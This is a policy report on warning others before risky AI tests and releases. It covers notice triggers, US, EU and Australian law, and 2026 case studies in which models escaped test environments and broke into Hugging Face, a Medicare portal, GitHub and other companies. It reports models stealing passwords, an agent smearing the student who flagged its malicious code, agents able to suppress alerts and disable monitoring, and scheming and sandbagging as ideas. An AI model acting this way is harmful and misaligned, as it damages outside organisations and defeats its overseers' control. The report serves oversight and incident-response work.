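The other half of the decision is what a recipient can do with the information. If 50 organisations already know, adding another with a 1% chance of leaking raises the total by about 0.6 percentage points. If a leak would cause $100 million of damage, the new recipient should be able to prevent at least $600,000 of damage by knowing early. A cloud company that can protect all its customers at once may easily pass this test. A firm that can only wait for the patch does not pass it, however trustworthy it is. (AI developers face a similar choice when they decide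 who gets early access to a model.)

Shortening the embargo also makes a leak less likely. If halving the time halves each organisation's chance of leaking, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak among 50 organisations falls from 39% to 22%. A sender can get some of this benefit by first telling the vendors that need months to write a patch, and later telling the security firms that need only days to update their products. But those told last may hear about the flaw from the press first, as US-CERT did.

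Researchers can also announce that a flaw exists without revealing how it works. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the names of the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It keeps the technical details secret. Companies that build the product into their own can then plan for a patch, for instance by keeping engineers free around the deadline. But attackers also learn which product to examine.

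## Deciding which AI tests and releases call for notice

Unlike a researcher who reports a known software flaw, an AI developer has to decide whether to send a notice before it knows what a new model can do or whether a test will go wrong. It therefore needs a trigger it can check in advance. The candidates are the computing power used in training, a score on a capability evaluation, the type of test, the start of internal use, and release.

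### Computing power

Legislators often base thresholds on the computing power used in training because developers can count it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same figure. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. Computing power is the earliest trigger because a developer has to arrange that much hardware beforehand, and so can know months before the first test of the finished model that notice will be due.

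A threshold based on training compute can miss smaller models that are dangerous. Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal to governments, warns that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It proposes starting with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, and perhaps adding one based on capabilities later. SB 53 counts any further training towards a model's total, but not the computing power the model uses when it runs, even though a model with more time and better tools can often do more.

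A model also crosses the computing-power threshold only once, and may then go through dozens of tests. An agency can therefore use computing power to identify which developers to keep on file, much as a fire department uses a chemical inventory to identify which warehouses to know about. The agency would need other information to decide which week to keep a team on call.

### Test scores

A developer could instead send notice when a model does well enough on a dangerous task, for example when it solves more than half of a set of hacking problems. This covers capable models of any size. But the score is known only after the test, so it can trigger notice of a later test or a release, but not of the test that produced it. A developer can partly solve this by testing an earlier or smaller version first and using that score to decide whether to give notice before testing the full model.

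A score also misses abilities that nobody tested for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 developers' published safety policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the policies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, which lets a company decide what counts as severe after seeing the result. A score may also be too low because the model performed badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

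### The type of test

The tester can identify the type of test from the plan, before running anything. Live internet access, reduced safeguards and real targets make harm to outsiders more likely.

Live internet access gives the model a route to other people's computers. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials it treated as within the test's scope. Reduced safeguards make a model more likely to attempt an attack when it finds such a route. A real target is a working system whose owner has agreed to the test, as European banks do when they hire red teams. The owner's suppliers and customers may not have agreed, and they could suffer if the system fails.

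This trigger can prompt notice days or weeks before a test, as soon as the tester has a plan. But it misses tests that the tester wrongly believes are sealed off. If someone has misconfigured the test environment, the plan will still list "no internet access" and no one will send notice. It is safer to ask what the model could reach if one barrier failed, though more tests will then require notice.

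### Internal use and release

Employees often work with a model long before the public can. OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it in 2023. Giving notice when employees start using a model covers accidents in everyday work, such as a coding agent changing a system it shouldn't touch, but comes too late for evaluations done before then. The starting point is also hard to define. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risks before they use a model "extensively internally", but it doesn't specify how many employees that means.

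A release has a clear date and is the right trigger for notifying responders about possible misuse by customers, but notice tied to release comes too late for anything that happens inside the company before then.

Early access falls between internal use and general release. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to even one outside party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A security firm that gets an unreleased model to look for flaws in its own software may be both using and evaluating the model. A notice rule should therefore specify whether it covers early access.

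### Reporting the skills that come first

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose that developers report *precursory capabilities*, the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires, before a model has the dangerous ability itself. They compare a model to a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to pick the lock, which takes a steady hand and some knowledge of locks, and before that must be able to hold the tools.

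Developers would agree on these skills and sort them into zones by how close they are to a *red line*, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. When an internal evaluation first detected one of the skills, the developer would tell its country's AI safety institute, a government body with technical experts on AI. As coordinator, the institute would share the information with institutes abroad that could keep it secure, and would protect it more strictly the closer a skill was to the red line.

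Pistillo and Stix use the example of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the outermost zone, a model can reason that somebody might be overseeing it. Further in, it can reason about pursuing its goals covertly, and then about the need to undermine its overseers. Next, it can achieve its goals covertly and lie about its capabilities, and then achieve its goals covertly under strong oversight. At the red line, it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing. A developer that reported only this last ability might never report anything, because a model with that ability could cheat on the test designed to detect it.

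The same difficulty starts earlier, once the model can lie about its capabilities. Notices would therefore be most reliable in the outer zones, where developers can still trust their tests. But the skills in those zones are very common. Any current frontier model can reason about oversight, so an institute would learn almost nothing from a notice that a model can do this. The proposal also depends on researchers knowing which skills a model must have before it can acquire others. Pistillo and Stix offer their chart as an illustration and expect others to work out the links between skills in more detail.

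Even a rough order of skills would help developers give notice in time, because the result of one test could trigger notice of the next. A developer might first test whether a model can find known flaws, then whether it can write a working attack, and then whether it can get through a whole practice network unaided. If the model passes the second test, the developer has good reason to warn responders before running the third.

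### What the laws require

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York cover reporting after an incident more than notice before an activity. None requires a developer to announce a planned capability evaluation to the people it might affect.

| Law | Before an incident | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the "high impact" condition or the developer knows it will | Report on a serious incident without undue delay |
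| California, SB 53 | Public report before or at release; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same reports and summaries; a disclosure statement at least every two years | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

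The European notice comes closest to an early warning. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer may know before training ends that the training will pass that figure. But Pistillo and Stix object that when a test reveals a capability, notice two weeks after the discovery is too late. The notice also concerns the model rather than the developer's plans for it.

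Developers can show that they comply with the act by signing its voluntary Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires signatories to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A framework describes how a company manages risk in general, so it is a kind of standing notice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

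In California, the public report on a new model can come out at release, which leaves responders no lead time. Developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If employees start using a model the day after the developer sends a summary, the office may not read about it for nearly three months. The office must also restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so a company whose systems might be at risk won't receive them.

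California's SB 53 requires developers to report *critical safety incidents*, which it defines narrowly. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Another is a death or injury after someone steals the model or the developer loses control of it. A third is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Under this definition, a developer would probably not have to report a model that broke into three companies during a test and hurt nobody.

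New York copied these definitions but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an article on the law firm Wiley's site. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. Each large developer must also name three contacts for questions from the government. This could save time in an emergency, but the state will leave the contacts out of its published list of developers, so a company under attack can't look them up there. The office in charge may add its own reporting requirements, and it could perhaps use that power to ask for notice before tests.

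President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 came closer to requiring advance notice than the two state laws do. It required companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training very large models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but not their plans for such tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the June 2026 federal framework for government access to models before release is voluntary.

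Faster incident reports would not replace advance notice. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers report incidents with released models within 24 hours of discovering them. Before releasing a model, the developer would write an argument that the model does not threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This definition would include near misses that California's leaves out. But the 24 hours start when the developer discovers the problem, and a responder already dealing with an unexplained break-in may need to know sooner.

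### Whether EU law covers tests

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as Apollo Research quotes it, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawyers and the Commission disagree about how this exclusion applies when a test affects outsiders.

In October 2026 the EU AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put a model into service because it escaped from a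 test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both from the Euronews report.

Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption better, since nobody has sold an escaped model or put it to use. The official has a practical argument, because under Scannell's reading a developer could cause damage across Europe without breaking the act, as long as it was running a test. Other arguments might narrow the exemption. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may cover models that companies never release. The article *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption leaves out testing in real-world conditions. But that term means temporary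 trials with human participants and prior approval, which hardly describes a hacking test that reaches the internet by mistake.

The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

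Even if the official's view prevails, the act won't require notice before a test, because on that view it applies only after the escape. It might still encourage notice, since a developer that could be fined for assessing risks badly would have a reason to show that it had warned the people at risk.

### What developers have promised

Where the law doesn't require notice, responders depend on what developers have promised. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the leading developers agreed that, "as appropriate", they would give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. The commitments don't require this before release.

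Pistillo and Stix compared the policies of three companies in late 2024. Anthropic made the firmest promise, to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of its security scale, but it was unclear when it would do so. Google DeepMind was exploring whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a threshold. OpenAI did not promise in its policy to notify the government, but it did promise to publish scorecards of each model's risks, without a fixed date. It published the scorecard for GPT-4o 86 days after releasing the model, and the one for o1-preview on the day of release. Companies revise these policies often, so the comparison may not reflect what they promise now.

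Stelling and colleagues found similar looseness across all 12 policies in 2025. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. The scores cover all of risk management, including notice to governments, and measure what the documents promise, not what the companies do.

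A security agency can't schedule staff around a promise to share information "as appropriate". California may have made companies even less willing to be specific, because it can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, and a promise of 14 days' notice is much easier to break than a promise to consider giving notice.

### Two tests in two hundred

If a rule requires notice of every test of a dangerous ability, responders may overlook the few notices that matter. For example, if five developers each run 40 such tests a year and two of the tests affect outsiders, only two of the 200 notices matter. The Air Canada crew overlooked a runway closure that was listed after only 14 less urgent notices.

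Developers could narrow the trigger for notice in several ways. The figures below are invented, including the half hour that a responder takes to read and check each notice. One of the two harmful tests had a planned internet connection, and in the other the AI got out of an environment that the testers thought was sealed.

| Trigger | Notices a year | Harmful tests announced | Responder's time |
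|---|---|---|---|
| Any test of a dangerous ability | 200 | 2 of 2 | 100 hours |
| Reduced safeguards, and the model could reach the internet if one barrier failed | 60 | 2 of 2 | 30 hours |
| Reduced safeguards and a planned internet connection | 20 | 1 of 2 | 10 hours |

In this example, the middle trigger is clearly better than the broadest because it announces the same two harmful tests and saves 70 hours. The narrowest saves another 20 hours but misses a harmful test. That is worthwhile only if notice of the missed test would have saved the responder less than 20 hours of work, and a team can easily spend longer than that tracing an unexplained break-in. If ten responders read every notice and each harmful test affects only one of them, the narrowest trigger saves them 200 hours in total compared with the middle one, and the choice is much less obvious. A coordinator that filtered the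 notices would reduce the time responders spend on them.

A developer would find it hard to judge from its own experience whether its trigger is any good. If each test has a 1% chance of affecting outsiders, independently of the others, the chance that a developer gets through 40 tests without harming anyone is:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

In about two years out of three, all of a developer's notices will turn out to be unnecessary, and its staff may conclude they can stop sending them. Across all five developers, the chance of a year without harm is only about 13%. Developers would therefore learn more by pooling their records, including those of tests that escaped containment without causing damage.

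Developers could also combine a narrow trigger with standing notice. Each of the five could send responders a list of its current models and the kinds of tests it runs, along with a 24-hour phone number, and update this information every three months. That would add 20 messages a year to the 20 event notices from the narrowest trigger. Responders would still get no warning of the test that escaped from the supposedly sealed environment, but they would know which five companies to call.

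## Giving notice before a dangerous AI test

In 2026, AI models got into other people's computers during tests and training at several organisations. The people affected found out afterwards, some of them months later. Four cases are documented well enough to examine what advance notice would have changed.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models, ran the different tests in the second row of the table. Most of the dates come from the organisations responsible. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

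| Case | Models reached outside systems | Those responsible noticed | They told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
| Irregular's tests for four developers | From April or May | Anthropic 24 July; other developers told in late July | Anthropic from 27 July | Anthropic 30 July; Meta 5 August; OpenAI by the end of August; Google 18 September |
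| OpenAI and the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication | 4 August |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computers, with some safeguards switched off, when the models got out of the test environment. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July.

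OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July responders found that the models had taken control of some software in the research environment. OpenAI told the software's developer, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The models were on the internet again just after midnight.

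Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, after an alarm about its systems led it to Hugging Face passwords that the models had collected. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

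A standing contact would have helped most during that week. With an emergency number for each large developer, Hugging Face could have asked on 13 July whether any of their tests had gone wrong. OpenAI would have benefited too, because its tests were still running on 19 July, when models broke further into its own research systems.

An event notice might have limited the attack itself. On 7 July OpenAI knew that it was restarting tests of models that had just taken over part of their surroundings. A message to Hugging Face that day would have given it four days to arrange extra cover for the weekend. OpenAI's records contained a reason to warn Hugging Face in particular. In May, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools) had used other people's Hugging Face accounts, in work that OpenAI considers unconnected with the July attack.

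OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would be enough time for a useful failure alert. But this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and OpenAI did not keep the tests stopped after the alarms went off in June and early July.

### Irregular's tests

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular for hacking tests. Anthropic told its models that they were attacking an imaginary company and had no internet access. The models did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

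Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company started checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found three break-ins on Friday 24 July and contacted Irregular and the victims the following Monday. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed.

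The most useful notice here would have been between Irregular and its customers. If Irregular had sent the developer a short description of each test, including which connections were open, and required the developer to confirm it, somebody would probably have spotted the misunderstanding. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting and agreeing on each test's set-up.

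The victims needed a failure alert because a company that doesn't know its passwords have been taken has no reason to change them. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the model took passwords and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. The two or three months that passed before Anthropic looked mattered much more than its weekend delay.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the break-ins to May (Anthropic dates its earliest to April) and reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. The four developers then announced the break-ins separately over seven weeks. According to Ortutay, Google was the last to do so, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. An Irregular spokesperson had linked Meta's case to Anthropic's in early August, but Irregular waited for all its customers to comment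 before publishing its own account. Responders would have learned much sooner that one supplier's mistake was behind all these cases if a coordinator had received a single notice in late July.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was using an agent to research medical spending, not testing a dangerous ability. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal information.

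Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of training and test runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 35 hours later during a daily check. It did not go to the agency's security centre, which works around the clock.

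The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but Services Australia didn't ask for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to send the email, which then sat unread for a day and a half. Writing to the security centre would have shortened the total delay by less than 2%, while a failure alert on 12 August would have shortened it by about a third. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but it accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

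An event notice would not have helped. OpenAI could hardly have announced billions of runs, and no one writing a notice for a research task about medical spending would have thought to mention a break-in at an Australian agency.

### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British government, deliberately gave its models internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. This went on from 25 July until 28 July, when an alarm went off and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

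AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security agency, on the same day, according to Out-Law. It also told GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, before publishing its account, and the two worked together to clean up what the agents had left there. AISI's was the fastest of the four failure alerts, and as part of the government, it presumably knew whom to contact.

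It was also the case best suited to an event notice. AISI had chosen the dates, the internet access and the reduced safeguards, so it could have told GitHub about them beforehand and asked for a contact who could close accounts quickly.

The people affected had no warning and had to work out what was happening themselves. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas realised that code the agent had offered to a GitHub project was malicious and warned the maintainer. The agent used a second account to try to discredit the student, but the maintainer refused the code. If GitHub had known about the test, it could have connected a complaint from either of them with AISI.

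AISI might not have thought of GitHub, though. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to approach real people. By its own account, it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

Testers also need to warn one another. An Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded. Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests two days before those actions began, but its account mentions no alert to others testing its models before the public announcement on 30 July. A message on 23 July would have given AISI a reason to review its own arrangements.

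### Victims nobody foresaw

A developer can't warn victims it didn't anticipate. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model examined roughly 9,000 possible targets before it got into one. Even if Anthropic had been able to warn all their owners, all but one of the warnings would have been false alarms.

Some of the victims were easier to predict. Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website's. It normally checks for this but missed the match. A second check just before the test would have let Irregular change the name or warn the owner. Large platforms are also predictable, because so many people keep code and data on them. GitHub, Hugging Face and PyPI, the public registry of Python software, all appear in the 2026 cases.

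For everyone else, a failure alert can work without identifying in advance who will be affected. SpaceX doesn't know beforehand which aircraft a failed rocket will endanger, so its hotline goes to the FAA, which can identify them. A developer could similarly agree on an emergency contact with a national incident response team. If a model escaped, the developer would tell the team which systems the model had reached, and the team would find their owners.

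This only works once the tester has noticed the failure. AISI took about three days to notice, and OpenAI took eight days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in. The other two cases took between roughly eight weeks and three months. Better monitoring would shorten these delays, but an agent may interfere with it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI found agents in use inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

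Victims can also use standing contacts to reach developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. A victim who suspects an AI agent could call the national team, which could then ask every developer on its list. This can work even if nobody foresaw who the victim would be and the developer's monitoring missed the intrusion. But it fails if the victim notices nothing, as happened at the two companies that Anthropic reached.

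Sometimes an outsider is the first to notice an incident. On 28 September, according to Ortutay, the research group Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had apparently tried to break into the website of its national library and archives in May and June. Transluce was not confident that the agents were OpenAI's. With a list of developers' emergency contacts, Canadian officials could have asked every developer on it whether the agents were theirs.

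So the objection is a good one against sending event notices to victims, but much weaker against keeping standing contacts. Those contacts still do little good when a developer takes two months to notice a break-in.

### Better isolation

Testers have mostly responded by trying to contain the models. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. A developer that can only choose one of isolation and notice should choose isolation, because it prevents harm without requiring anyone else to act. Isolation would have prevented the break-ins at Irregular and AISI.

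OpenAI had meant to seal the environment from which its models reached Hugging Face. It repaired that environment after the alarm of 5 July, but the models got out again through a previously unknown flaw. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

Even very good isolation leaves some failures. In the earlier example, five developers ran 200 dangerous tests a year between them, each with a 1% chance of affecting outsiders. If better isolation cut that to 0.1%, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would fall from 87% to:

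1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

That is still nearly one year in five. The remaining failures are also likely to be surprising, since testers will have fixed the problems they knew about. Giving notice costs little compared with rebuilding a test environment, so a developer can reasonably do both.

### Realism and blame

Banks don't tell most of their staff about a red team test because the test measures how those staff react. A capability evaluation measures the model, so if OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its tests, a model that stayed in its environment would have scored the same. Notice would spoil the result only if the test also measured real defenders, and in that case the testers can notify a small control team on the defenders' side.

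Publishing the notice could also cause a problem, because a model with internet access might read it and realise that it was in a test. Anthropic's models considered whether the systems around them were real, and their conclusions affected what they did next. Sending the notice privately would largely avoid this.

Notice could also make it easier to blame the victims. Irregular mentions in its account that the website its customers' models broke into lacked several common security practices. If Irregular had warned the owner first, it could have added that the owner ignored the warning. By contrast, California's attorney general argues in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

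The worry about blame is most serious for small organisations, which can do little with a general warning but could later be blamed for not acting on it. It is less serious for a national response team or a large platform, whose staff watch for attacks anyway. The sender can also state in the notice that it remains responsible for the test.

Fear of liability may discourage developers from giving notice. In its complaint, California calls the attack on Hugging Face “entirely foreseeable”. If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face beforehand, the state could have used the warning as evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against giving notice, unless legislators bar courts from treating it as an admission of fault.

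### Whom to tell about a planned test

Each possible recipient can do something different with a notice.

| Recipient | Before the test | If the test goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own security staff | Learn what the test should look like; put someone on call | Stop the test, cut its connections and send the failure alert |
| The testing vendor | Confirm which connections are open; check invented names against real ones | Stop similar tests for other customers and tell those customers |
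| Network and cloud providers | Check from outside that the blocked connections really are blocked | Cut off the machines, keep the records and identify other customers affected |
| The national incident response team | Record the dates and the emergency contact | Find and warn the owners of affected systems; match victims' reports to the test |
| Owners of systems in scope | Agree on limits, make backups and warn suppliers | Restore their systems and tell their own customers |

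Security staff need notice first because they have to start the failure alert, but once they know about a test, they may dismiss signs of a real failure as part of it. On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced the alarm to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call saw no need to stop the evaluation. The notice therefore has to state which behaviour means the test has failed, for example any contact with a system outside the test environment.

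OpenAI is now writing down such conditions, along with who may stop a test. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if alerted staff don't respond quickly.

The vendor can check the set-up, but it has very little time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulated attacks on a new model. That is too short to give outsiders a week's notice, so the developer should send the notice when it books the test. One notice should cover the whole set of runs, because nobody could read a separate notice for each. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and its three break-ins happened in six of them.

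A provider may be able to see connections that the tester believes are closed. But in an emergency, the tester may need help from a provider that has no part in the test. On their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used an application that someone else was running on the cloud service Modal. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. Keeping cloud companies' emergency contacts on file is more practical than sending event notices, because the developer can't notify every company that a model might pass through.

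The national team is the best recipient when the victim is unknown. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had also written to the directorate, the directorate could have started work the day the email arrived. But a model can reach any country, and a developer may know only the team in its own. That team would then have to pass the alert to its counterpart abroad.

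The developer already needs permission from the owners of the systems in scope, but it can more easily forget to notify their suppliers. If a bank lets a model attack its payment system, the company that hosts the system needs to know whom to call before it treats the test as a crime.

### What developers promise and governments ask for

Since July, no developer appears to have promised to warn outsiders before a dangerous test. OpenAI's plan covers isolation, monitoring, training and its response to incidents. Its new procedure will specify who coordinates “affected-party notifications where appropriate”, but those go out after a model has misbehaved. Anthropic has promised more monitoring and closer checks on its vendors. Irregular wants developers and testers to agree beforehand on how to share evidence, such as records of what a model did. Such an agreement would speed up alerts about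 failures.

Government officials have also focused on control and response. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, called for safeguards, real-time oversight and “clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens” (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October were partly about containment.

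Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the response to the Medicare break-in. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examines companies' reporting obligations, the government's cooperation with AI firms, and how agencies pass warnings to one another. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, which could require AI firms to keep an emergency contact with the national team.

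California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop allegedly unlawful practices and end an alleged public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

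Xinhua's list of remedies does not include advance notice, but a judge who ordered OpenAI to end the nuisance could require it. According to the complaint, disclosure has been incomplete even after incidents. OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

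## Telling security agencies before an AI release

If a developer tells security agencies about a model in advance, the agencies can press hospitals, banks and power companies to fix their systems before the release. Neither the agencies nor the developer can predict who will be attacked. When a test goes wrong, the developer can search its records for the systems its model reached, but once other people are using a released model, the developer may never learn whom they attacked.

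In the United States, much of this work would fall to two agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the companies that run essential services.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he didn't want to “get in the way of that lead” over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version he signed on 2 June cut the time for government review before release from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any licensing, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

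The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with releases mainly in Section 3. Clause (a) requires the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director making the determination. Just Security considers hacking ability a sound basis for review because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a flaw. Experts disagree much more about how to measure whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

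Developers can't know when notice is due if the threshold is secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but wants officials to publish which kinds of ability bring a model under the rules. Export controls worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that made a product subject to controls, but kept its assessment methods classified.

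Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30-day period ends when early access begins, so the government could see a model well before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum. Agencies would find the clause hard to plan around because a developer could still satisfy it by handing over its model the afternoon before early access.

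Clause (c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limit applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws already give to agencies, including export controls.

The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of essential services can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate its members' searches for flaws so that they don't duplicate or disrupt one another, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. CISA also has to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

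### Testing agreements and the August framework

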